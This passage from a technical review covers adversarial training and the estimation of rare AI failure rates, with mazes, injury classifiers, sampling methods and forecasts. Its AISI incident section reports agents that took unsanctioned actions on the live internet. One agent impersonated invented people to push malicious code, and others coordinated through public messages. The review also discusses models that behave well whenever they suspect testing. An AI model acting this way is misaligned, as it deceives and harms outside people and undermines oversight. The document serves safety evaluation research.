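| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the policies still did well in ordinary mazes but competently pursued the wrong goal in the telling ones. In Keys and Chests, each key opens one chest. Ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. Telling mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a policy that valued keys for their own sake wasted time collecting more than it could use.

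Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared random training with the robust form of level replay and with ACCEL, which also edits stored mazes to produce similar ones. They tried two estimates of regret. The practical one subtracted the policy's current average reward from the highest reward ever achieved in a maze. The ideal one used an exact calculation of the best possible reward instead of the highest achieved.

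In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method taught the mouse to go to the cheese when 1% of mazes were telling, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three tasks even at a share of 1 in 100,000. Judging by the reported settings, a training run at that share probably drew fewer than 20 telling mazes at random, but ACCEL could make more of them by moving walls or the mouse without moving the cheese.

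In the two cheese tasks, a run with the search took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for random training, because the search needs extra episodes to score scenarios. In Cheese on a Dish, an agent given longer random training gradually learned the right goal at a share of 1 in 1,000. But at lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of random training left the agent less robust than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

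Unlike the ideal search in the second theorem, the real methods did worse as telling mazes became rarer. Their success depended heavily on whether the generator could produce such mazes. Level replay can't repeat a maze that it has never drawn, so when training included no telling mazes and edits couldn't create them, the search couldn't find any. When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese freely, the mouse learned the right goal even though every randomly drawn maze had the cheese in the corner.

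The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than random training. In a maze with only three chests, a policy seldom opens them all by luck. If it has never opened more than one and now opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, although it could do much better. In an ordinary maze where it once opened three chests and now averages two, its estimated regret is one chest, so the search stores that maze instead. ACCEL then made matters worse by producing more mazes like the ones it had wrongly stored.

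The researchers also tested the successful policies in one maze, moving the cheese through 122 positions. Some of these policies failed to get the cheese at certain positions although they succeeded at nearby ones.

In Cheese on a Dish, the policy's input showed the dish in six channels and the cheese in one, which made the dish easier to learn. When each had one channel, every method was fairly robust, including random training. The experiments therefore show that regret can help when a network leans towards the wrong goal, but they do not measure how often networks do so in practice.

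### Redwood's injury filter

In a well-known early experiment on language models, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had a model add one sentence to three-sentence story excerpts in 2022. A separate classifier was meant to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt, and letting an injury through counted as the catastrophe. The researchers adversarially trained only the classifier.

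The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples from fan fiction. In each of three further rounds, they collected injurious passages that the classifier had wrongly accepted, had people label them, and trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. Contractors wrote the first round's passages by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased those for the second, and contractors used a rewriting tool to produce more for the third. To keep the comparison fair, each new set replaced an equal number of the original examples.

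The main result was the average time that contractors needed to find one more passage that fooled the classifier:

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training had roughly doubled the effort. The passages that still got through also seemed somewhat less severe, though this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier.

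Adversarial training did not visibly improve the classifiers on ordinary text. Among 100,033 randomly sampled passages, 2,447 contained an injury, and every classifier missed two or three of them, including the one trained without adversarial examples. If the later rounds had halved the true miss rate, the expected number of misses would have dropped from two to one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the reliability came from a very strict threshold, which made the classifiers reject about a quarter of harmless passages. These rejections did little harm because the system could generate another continuation, and readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. A task with fewer acceptable answers might not allow such a strict threshold.

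Redwood Research had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious continuation. It later concluded that the project had fallen well short: random sampling still found failures, adversarial training had not reduced their rate, and some egregious failures remained. The team did not think it had shown that the approach doesn't work, since poor choices in training could explain the results. Redwood Research added a note to its original announcement, calling the tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results".

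The study is also hard to interpret because the classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues thought that many of its errors came from limited ability. A classifier that can't detect that a sentence implies an injury will let it through even if it was trained to block such sentences. A larger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but that would be little evidence about whether adversarial training can correct a capable model with the wrong goal.

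Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model as an automated adversary, without success. RePULSe uses such a model, but only on a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't extend the range of situations in training.

### Generated scenarios for alignment training

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online essay, proposes extending that range. Developers train assistants mostly on conversations and limited tasks, and rely on good behaviour carrying over to decisions with much higher stakes. The essay recommends generating scenarios around those decisions and training on them directly. In one example, a user argues persuasively that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model faces a strong argument that its real goal isn't the one its developer gave it. In a third, the model realises that it could influence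 the people around it to make the world run in ways that nearly everyone would prefer.

The essay distinguishes two kinds of breadth, using the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. If all the training forks have three to five tines, the network may fail on a fork with two or six. The remedy is to add unusual forks, which for an assistant means adding new kinds of decision. The network may also fail when the background or lighting is new, although neither affects whether something is a fork. The remedy for this is to vary the surroundings, which for an assistant means varying the length, details and context of each scenario.

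In terms of the first theorem, the proposal raises the share of telling scenarios. If a million training episodes contain 100 of them, raising the share to 1% means adding about 10,000. That is a small addition, which fits the essay's expectation that the overhead could be low. With random training, the grid-world experiments needed a share between 1% and 10%, but there is no reason to expect the same threshold for a language model. Searching for regret might require fewer telling scenarios, if someone could estimate the best response to each scenario.

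That estimate is hard to make because people may disagree about the best response. The essay accepts that developers must think carefully about how they want a system to handle such edge cases. Without an agreed answer, the assumption that the reward is right in revealing scenarios fails.

The main risk the essay raises comes from training a model to reach particular conclusions about its own goals. If most of its training rewarded seeking power and a final stage taught it to call itself a helpful assistant, a model that reasons well might eventually decide that the final stage was mistaken. If the rest of the training agrees with the stated goal, the extra scenarios could settle a question that would otherwise be open. The essay doesn't claim that broader data would solve alignment. It reports no experiment of its own and relies on results from other areas, such as a flight controller that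 was trained entirely in varied simulations and then worked in the real world. It suggests starting with simple fine-tuning experiments to see how much the method helps.

### Three objections to adversarial training

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why a system might still cause a catastrophe after such training. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything leading to large-scale harm, when checking every suggestion during deployment would take too many resources.

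Both sets of experiments offer some support for the idea that correcting some failures also corrects similar ones. This is the usual reply to the objection that users will reach inputs the search never considered. Redwood's classifier became harder to fool with the rewriting tool even before it had trained on any passages made with that tool. In some of the maze experiments, the cheese stayed in a small area around the corner throughout training, but search-based training improved the mouse's performance with the cheese anywhere in the maze. However, the blind spots show that this kind of generalisation can be incomplete.

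The second objection is that some users will search for failures on purpose and put more effort into it than the developer did. Adversarial training can make failures take longer to find. At 20 minutes per success, 1,000 hours of work would produce about 3,000 passages that fool Redwood's classifier, while at 44 minutes it would produce about 1,400. That is an improvement, but still far from Redwood's original aim of none.

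The third objection is that a capable model with harmful aims may behave well whenever it suspects it is in training. A search for regret would then find little, because the model would earn a high reward in every scenario it believed was a test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues partly answer worries about more capable systems by arguing that greater capability should also produce better searches. It is an open question whether the search would improve faster than the model's ability to recognise it.

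The Alignment Research Center proposes estimating how likely a search is to find a failure, instead of waiting for it to find one. Even a model that is very good at recognising tests will probably make a mistake occasionally. If it does so once in a billion scenarios, a search through a million of them has only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. But its probability of causing a catastrophe may be far higher than that of a harmless model, which would hardly ever produce a complex and dangerous plan by accident. A rough estimate of that probability could be enough to tell the two apart, even without an example of failure. The Center conceded that its estimation methods had not yet outperformed ones based on importance sampling, and that it didn't know how to build the catastrophe detector its methods require.

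## Measuring failure rates too small for ordinary testing

A developer who has trained a policy to handle a rare, dangerous scenario still needs to know how often it fails. The simplest way is to run episodes under normal conditions and count the failures. When failures are rare, this takes a very large number of episodes, so researchers test under conditions that make failures more likely and then adjust the result to estimate the failure rate under normal conditions.

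### What a clean test proves

A policy with an overall failure rate of p gets through n independent episodes without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean episodes, a developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean episodes, or about 4.7 million if the policy fails once along the way.

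A policy has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. One that fails on average once in 2 million episodes has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million without a failure, and one that fails once in 10 million has a 74% chance.

Estimating the rate takes even more testing than showing that it is low. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of episodes needed for a relative error of e:

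n > (1 − p) / (p × e²)

An error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the policy fails once in a billion episodes, that means 100 billion episodes.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show with 95% confidence that the car is worth deploying, the company would have to drive it about 300 million miles without an accident, and might have to start again after every software change.

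The episodes must also be independent. If a simulator runs each of 30,000 scenarios 100 times, and nothing varies between the repeats, the company has 3 million results but only 30,000 trials. The bound is then one in 10,000 instead of one in a million.

Direct testing can miss failures even when it uses as many episodes as training did. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, using fewer than 300,000 episodes. The finished policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a test of 300,000 episodes would have had a 6.5% chance of producing no falls. The researchers also tested 50 versions of the policy directly, but 36 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36.

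### A high failure rate in an unusual test

An experiment that produces many failures can also be hard to interpret. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge set on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in 10 of which an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The gravest case involved an agent that wanted an open-source project to accept malicious code. It posed as several invented people to pressure a maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

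Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4.5% to 14% if the runs were alike and independent, but they were neither. Nine of the ten affected runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all, a rate of about 21%. The tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs. The other five models had no affected runs in 44 runs between them, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

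The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Some of the ten runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one did, so the interval is too narrow.

The test conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope, but other agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people outside the test. AISI could not determine to what extent the agents believed the situation was fictional, and says it cannot yet estimate how likely such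 behaviour is elsewhere.

The 8% is a rough conditional failure rate for one strange scenario. Converting it to an overall rate requires knowing how often deployed agents meet similar conditions. If agents met such conditions in 1 of 100,000 tasks and failed at the same rate, this scenario would add 8 failures per 10 million tasks. At 1 in 1,000, it would add 800. The test doesn't measure how often these conditions occur, but it shows that the failure can happen, which a test under ordinary conditions might have missed.

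The count also depends on noticing the failures. AISI discovered the problem when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. It then reviewed all the runs, and it is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. If a grader catches only half of failures and finds none in n episodes, the test shows only that the true rate is below 6/n, rather than 3/n.

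### Placing episodes in the dangerous scenario

Take the earlier example of a scenario that occurs in 1 of 10,000 episodes and in which the policy fails 20% of the time. In 10,000 ordinary episodes, a developer would expect to see the scenario once and to see 0.2 failures. If the developer instead places 5,000 episodes in the scenario, about 1,000 of them will fail. The overall failure rate from this scenario is then

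0.0001 × 1,000/5,000 = 2 in 100,000

with a standard error of about 3%. By the formula from Corso and colleagues, direct testing would need about 62 million episodes for the same precision.

This is importance sampling again, used for measurement instead of training. Each failure has an importance weight of 0.0001, so the result is only as accurate as the developer's estimate of how often the scenario occurs.

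These 5,000 episodes also provide no information about failures elsewhere. If the developer runs another 5,000 episodes of ordinary driving and sees no failures, the 3/n upper bound on the failure rate there is 60 in 100,000, or 30 times the rate just measured. The overall rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 62 in 100,000. To narrow this range, the developer has to find out where else the policy fails.

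### Learning where a policy fails

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict failures from an episode's starting conditions, such as the shape of a track or the position of a robot's joints. The finished policy failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used failures from earlier in training, when the policy was weaker. Their method works as follows:

1. During training, record the starting conditions of each episode, how far training has progressed, and whether the policy fails.
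2. Train the network on these records to give a failure probability f for any starting conditions.
3. Draw starting conditions at their natural frequency, accept each with probability √f, and run the finished policy from the accepted ones.
4. Count each failure as 1/√f, and average over all the episodes run.
5. Multiply by the average of √f over a very large number of natural draws. This step is cheap because it involves no further episodes.

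If the network predicts a failure probability of 4% for one starting position and 0.01% for another, the method accepts the first 20% of the time and the second 1% of the time, which are the square roots of the predicted probabilities. A failure from the first position then counts a twentieth as much as a failure from the second. The square root comes from the earlier rule for sampling rates that minimise noise, with failure scored as 1 and success as 0.

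The predictions can all be off by the same factor without changing which positions the method tends to select or the final estimate. This matters because the early versions of the policy fail much more often than the finished one. They mainly need to fail in the same kinds of situations as the finished policy.

The researchers tested the method on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

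| Task | Direct testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate, car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor reduces testing much more for finding a failure than for estimating the failure rate, because a search can try the most dangerous starting position repeatedly, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. The humanoid's predictor took 70 minutes to train, so the search was only about 60 times as fast as direct testing, even though it used 3,100 times fewer episodes. When the researchers used the estimates to choose among the 50 versions of the humanoid policy, they picked one more than three times as reliable as the one they picked using direct testing.

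They also tried an alternative, rerunning the policy from every starting position where it had failed in training. This often found failures faster than direct testing, but for one humanoid policy it found none. That policy had learned to handle those positions but still failed from others.

The main danger is a predictor that overlooks one kind of failure. Suppose two faults cause equally many failures, but the predictor gives failures of the second kind such low probabilities that a typical test includes none. The estimate will usually be half the true rate, with no sign that anything is wrong. Very rarely, a test will include a failure of the second kind, and its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high. Importance sampling is therefore correct on average over many runs, but a single run can be badly wrong.

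Uesato and colleagues suggest running direct tests alongside the guided ones and trusting the direct result if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. They also argue that a predictor trained on weaker policies tends to overestimate danger, which is the safer error. But the method won't help if the finished policy fails in ways that earlier versions never did. This could be a serious limitation for advanced AI systems, because an early version may be unable to carry out a harmful plan that a later one could.

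### Steering an episode towards failure

An episode may start safely and become dangerous only because of what happens later. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, use an adversary that influences the environment at every step, for example by controlling other cars. It makes each possible event more or less likely according to the formula

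new probability = natural probability × v(next state) / v(current state)

where v is the probability that the policy will eventually fail from a given state. If the risk of failure is 0.4% now and would rise to 2% after another car changes lanes, the adversary makes that lane change five times as likely. The importance weight for this step is then one fifth.

If v were exactly right, every episode would end in failure and its weights would multiply to exactly 0.4%, so a single episode would be enough to measure the failure rate. But v at the start of the episode is itself the failure rate the developer wants to know. The method therefore starts with a rough guess and improves v and the adversary together as episodes come in. For small problems, Xu and colleagues prove that both converge to the right answer.

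They tested the method in a grid world where a trained agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving lava. The agent failed in about 4 of 1,000 episodes. The method's estimate converged to this rate after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for direct testing. However, its episodes were about four times as long, so it reduced the number of simulated steps only about ninefold. The agent's 0.4% failure rate is also easily high enough to measure with ordinary testing.

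As with oversampling in training, long episodes can make the weights extreme. An adversary may also learn one reliable way to cause a failure and neglect the others. Corso and colleagues trained several adversaries on a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep upright, and combined their results. They point out that including the natural distribution as one of the sources limits how noisy the estimate can become.

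In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated traffic to challenge a real automated car on a test track. They trained the traffic only on the safety-critical moments of each episode, where Liu and Feng argue the useful information lies. They reported that testing became 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast.

### Splitting a rare failure into steps

A different approach starts from near misses. A car that almost never hits a pedestrian may pass within two metres of one fairly often, within one metre less often, and within half a metre less often still. If each event contains the next, the probability of the last one, E₅ in a case with five events, is

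P(E₁) × P(E₂ given E₁) × … × P(E₅ given E₄)

If four steps each have a probability of 0.1 and a final step has a probability of 0.3, the overall probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. Each factor is large enough to measure with a modest number of episodes.

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published this method in 2001 as subset simulation, for use in engineering. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, adapted it to language models. Their version has four steps:

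1. Draw 1,000 scenarios at their natural frequency, run them, and rank them by how close each came to the failure.
2. Keep the worst 100. The mildest outcome among them sets the threshold for the next event, which has a probability of 0.1.
3. Make small random changes to these scenarios and run the new versions. If a new version falls short of the threshold, use the old one again. Continue until there are 1,000 scenarios past the threshold, which takes 900 new runs.
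4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the scenarios end in the failure itself. That share is the final factor.

The changes in step 3 follow a rule that keeps the scenarios in their natural proportions. Without this rule, the method would find bad outcomes but couldn't estimate how likely they are.

In the example above, the first batch takes 1,000 runs and the next four take 900 each, for a total of 4,600. Direct testing with 4,600 runs would produce only 0.14 failures on average. If all the scenarios in each batch were independent, the relative error of the estimate would be about 20%. Direct testing would need roughly 870,000 runs to match that. The real error is larger because the scenarios are not independent, since a slightly changed scenario is similar to the one it came from.

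The method depends on a score that rises gradually as the failure gets closer. Uesato and colleagues rejected such classical techniques because their own tests recorded only whether the policy failed. Even with a gradual score, the method can miss a failure that has no near misses. If a software fault makes a car accelerate suddenly on an empty road, the trips most similar to that one look safe, so the first step would discard them and concentrate on trips with narrow gaps between cars and pedestrians.

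### Random prompts and random responses

The randomness in a language model's failure probability can come from the choice of prompt, the choice of response, or both. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied rare outputs in models that always give the same response to the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues held the prompt fixed and sampled many responses. Eshra and colleagues sampled artificial prompts.

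| Work | What varies | What the probability means |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | The prompt, drawn from a chosen distribution | Share of prompts that lead to a particular output |
| Angell and colleagues | The response to one prompt | Share of responses that are harmful |
| Eshra and colleagues | The prompt, built from random numbers | Share of these prompts that lead to a severe response |

Of the two imaginary models described earlier, sampling responses to an ordinary prompt would reveal a risk only in the one that fails at random. The other always fails on the same query, so sampling prompts with fixed responses suits it.

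#### Estimates without an example of failure

Wu and Hilton worked on this problem with the Alignment Research Center. One method the Center has proposed for estimating a risk without an example of failure uses a simple statistical model to describe the range of activations (the numbers a network computes internally). The method starts from the distribution of inputs, works out how that range changes at each layer, and then estimates the probability of the harmful output.

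In the Center's example, an output counts as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once. If each of these is caused by a different internal feature, and each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No amount of sampling could measure a probability that small. But this estimate depends heavily on the features being independent. If one underlying condition activated all 20 together, the true probability would be 1%.

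#### Steered copies of a model

Angell and colleagues first asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions, without any tricks to get past their refusals. For each question, they compared 10,000 randomly sampled responses from each model with the single response it gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Another model judged which responses were harmful. The table shows the share of questions that led to at least one harmful response.

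| Model | Single response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase could come from the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of the questions would appear to have a harmful response even for a perfectly safe model. The result for Olmo suggests the judge makes this mistake less often, at most about twice in 100,000 of that model's responses. For failures rarer than that, the judge's errors could make up most of the flagged responses.

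Drawing 10,000 responses to every question is slow, so the researchers made an unsafe copy of each model. They recorded the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the copy was writing. The copy gives harmful responses far more often. The estimate for the original model is the average, over the copy's responses, of

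(original's probability of the response / copy's probability of the response) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

If half of 500 responses are harmful and the harmful ones have an average weight of 1 in 5,000, the original model's failure rate on that question is about 1 in 10,000.

The copy must not differ too much from the original, because the weight of a response is a product over all its tokens. If the copy makes each token of a harmful response just 5% more likely, it is about 17,000 times as likely as the original to produce a 200-token response. Angell and colleagues limit this by having the copy generate only the first part of a response and the original generate the rest. Switching after 20 tokens would reduce the ratio to about 2.7. They also blend the two models' probabilities at each token. They choose the strength of the steering, the switching point and the blend with an automatic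 search on a tenth of the questions.

The estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The researchers found similar reductions for sycophancy and made-up facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each. The advantage was greater when the behaviour was rarer.

The agreement is hard to assess at the lowest probabilities. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, directly sampling 10,000 responses has a 37% chance of finding no failures, and the comparison left out questions where direct sampling found none. Some estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one question, and 10,000 responses are too few to confirm a rate that small.

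A probability for one question also applies only to its exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rephrase each question in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective at eliciting harmful responses. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance of responding harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For one rewording, the estimate was 28%. If users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 versions, the average risk would be at least 1%, about 80,000 times the risk for the original wording. To estimate a failure rate in use, a developer would need to know how often people ask each version.

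The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested it on single questions and on models that don't reason at length before answering. They describe how to extend it to conversations, but every turn would add another factor to the weights.

#### RareTrap and artificial prompts

RareTrap, the method of Eshra and colleagues, needs only a model's responses, so it also works on commercial models. It draws 200 random numbers and uses them to pick the prompt's 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small, separate language model, the surrogate. Small changes to the 200 numbers produce related prompts, which the nested method requires.

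The researchers looked for responses that waste computing power, either by running to at least 20,000 tokens or by repeating themselves almost completely. The next table gives estimates for the long responses, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for every model. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran at high reasoning settings.

| Model | Probability of a response of 20,000 tokens or more | Runs |
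|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% | 3,700 |

In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have seen no text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts, but this fell to about 30% by the fourth level as the method moved towards prompts the filter let through. Part of the low estimate for Claude may therefore be due to the filter rather than the model.

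These figures don't show how often users will see such responses, because people don't write prompts by using random numbers to choose tokens. Even a different surrogate can change the result greatly. Nemotron Nano 9B produced overlong responses to 55% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.9% of those built from Qwen's. Eshra and colleagues say explicitly that the probabilities are for comparing models under one fixed set of conditions, not for estimating rates in deployment.

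They checked the method against direct sampling in four cases, with five runs in each, and the average estimate fell within the 95% interval every time. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events. The method may also be hard to apply to more serious harms. Response length increases one token at a time, but the judge that Angell and colleagues used for harmful questions gives only five scores, so many responses would tie. Eshra and colleagues warn that ties can bias the estimate at each level.

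## Forecasting rare failures from ordinary use

Importance sampling and nested events measure rare failures by provoking many of them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) warns that provoking severe failures can be dangerous even during a test. Developers can instead extrapolate from the ordinary inputs that came closest to causing a failure, or replay real conversations with a new model before its release.

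### Extending a line through the riskiest prompts

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 prompts and sees no failures. Some of the prompts will still have come closer to causing one than others. To measure how close, Jones and colleagues turn each prompt's elicitation probability p, its chance of getting a bad response, into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, and the highest scores in a large set of prompts tend to follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

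ln S ≈ a × ψ + b

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, gives some reason to expect this. The forecast takes three steps:

1. Rank the test prompts by score and estimate how rare each of the top ten is. The highest of 1,000 scores counts as roughly a 1-in-1,000 event, the second highest as 1 in 500, and so on.
2. Fit the line to these ten points.
3. Extend the line to n, the number of prompts expected in deployment. The forecast of the highest score is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts it back to a probability.

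In a made-up example, the ten highest scores from 1,000 prompts lie exactly on a line with a = −3.32 and b = −14.3. The first two rows of the table are the ends of the measured range, and the other three are forecasts.

| How rare the prompt is | Score ψ | Chance of a bad response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.53 | 1 in 100 |
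| 1 in 100,000 | −0.83 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a million | −0.14 | About 1 in 3 |

If the developer sampled one response to each test prompt, the chance of seeing any failure would be about 1 in 9,000. Yet a deployment of a million prompts would probably include at least one on which the model fails about a third of the time.

Measuring a probability of 1 in 100 million by sampling would take too many responses. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues therefore calculated the model's exact probability of writing one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it, which takes a single pass through the model. This leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 or 500 responses per prompt and correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. Angell and colleagues later extrapolated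 in a similar way from their own importance-sampling estimates to queries outside the test set.

The main experiments covered instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

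Some of the misses must have been very large, because the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same set of forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet system prompts that assigned it different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no test prompt had produced a probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

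The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests and used the same kinds of prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the linear trend to continue at larger scales, but checking that would take millions to billions of prompts.

### When the line misleads

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error of such a forecast into three main parts:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ sampling noise + curvature − missing kinds of input

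Because of sampling noise, the highest of 1,000 scores might be a 1-in-300 event or a 1-in-5,000 event. Its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,800, so the method, which assumes 1 in 1,000, tends to treat the top score as more common than it is. Scores then seem to rise faster with rarity than they do, and the forecast is usually too high. This could explain why only about a third of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. A different formula for the assumed rarities can remove the average bias but not the scatter.

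A straight-line forecast will be too high if the scores level off among the rarest prompts, and too low if they rise faster and faster.

Kinds of input missing from the test always make the forecast too low. Suppose that in the example above, one prompt in 5,000 belongs to an unusual kind that makes the model fail every time. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of including none of these. If it includes none, the line puts the highest risk among 10,000 prompts at 1 in 100, although about two of those prompts are certain to make the model fail. Fitting the line better wouldn't help if scores on common prompts carry no information about the unusual kind.

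Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The risk was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and for each, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the highest actual probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

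These figures come from each model's least favourable deployment size and from tests of only 44 prompts, far fewer than Jones and colleagues used. Larger tests can reverse the direction of the error. For a similar score on one of the models, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by always adding the same margin.

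### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small part representing the test and a large part representing deployment. They fit the line to the riskiest prompts in the small part and measure its squared distance from the highest scores in the large part. They then adjust the model's parameters to reduce that distance.

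Without a safeguard, this can reward a model for becoming predictably dangerous. In one run, the squared error on new prompts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks the parts of an update that would raise a prompt's risk score. It also adds a penalty or reward term that preserves the model's ordinary behaviour.

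The first main test was a game in which a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords held out of training, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60, and the typical error fell from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to less than 0.3. Training the model directly to lower the risk reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

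In the second test, an agent had to reach a goal in a grid world where about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. The new method reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for higher reward. It did better only after Schwarzer and Niekum applied a simple correction, fitted on the training layouts, to the forecasts for both agents. The error then fell by a factor of 52 with the new method and 26 with ordinary training.

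A failure can be predictable and still be severe. Suppose model A will fail on its riskiest prompt in deployment 1 time in 10,000, but the forecast of that rate may be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. Model B will fail on its riskiest prompt half the time, exactly as forecast. Model A is much safer, even though its failure rate is harder to forecast.

An accurate forecast prevents harm only if it changes what the developer does. The forecast for model B would justify cancelling the release, limiting the number of users or adding a filter before anyone is harmed.

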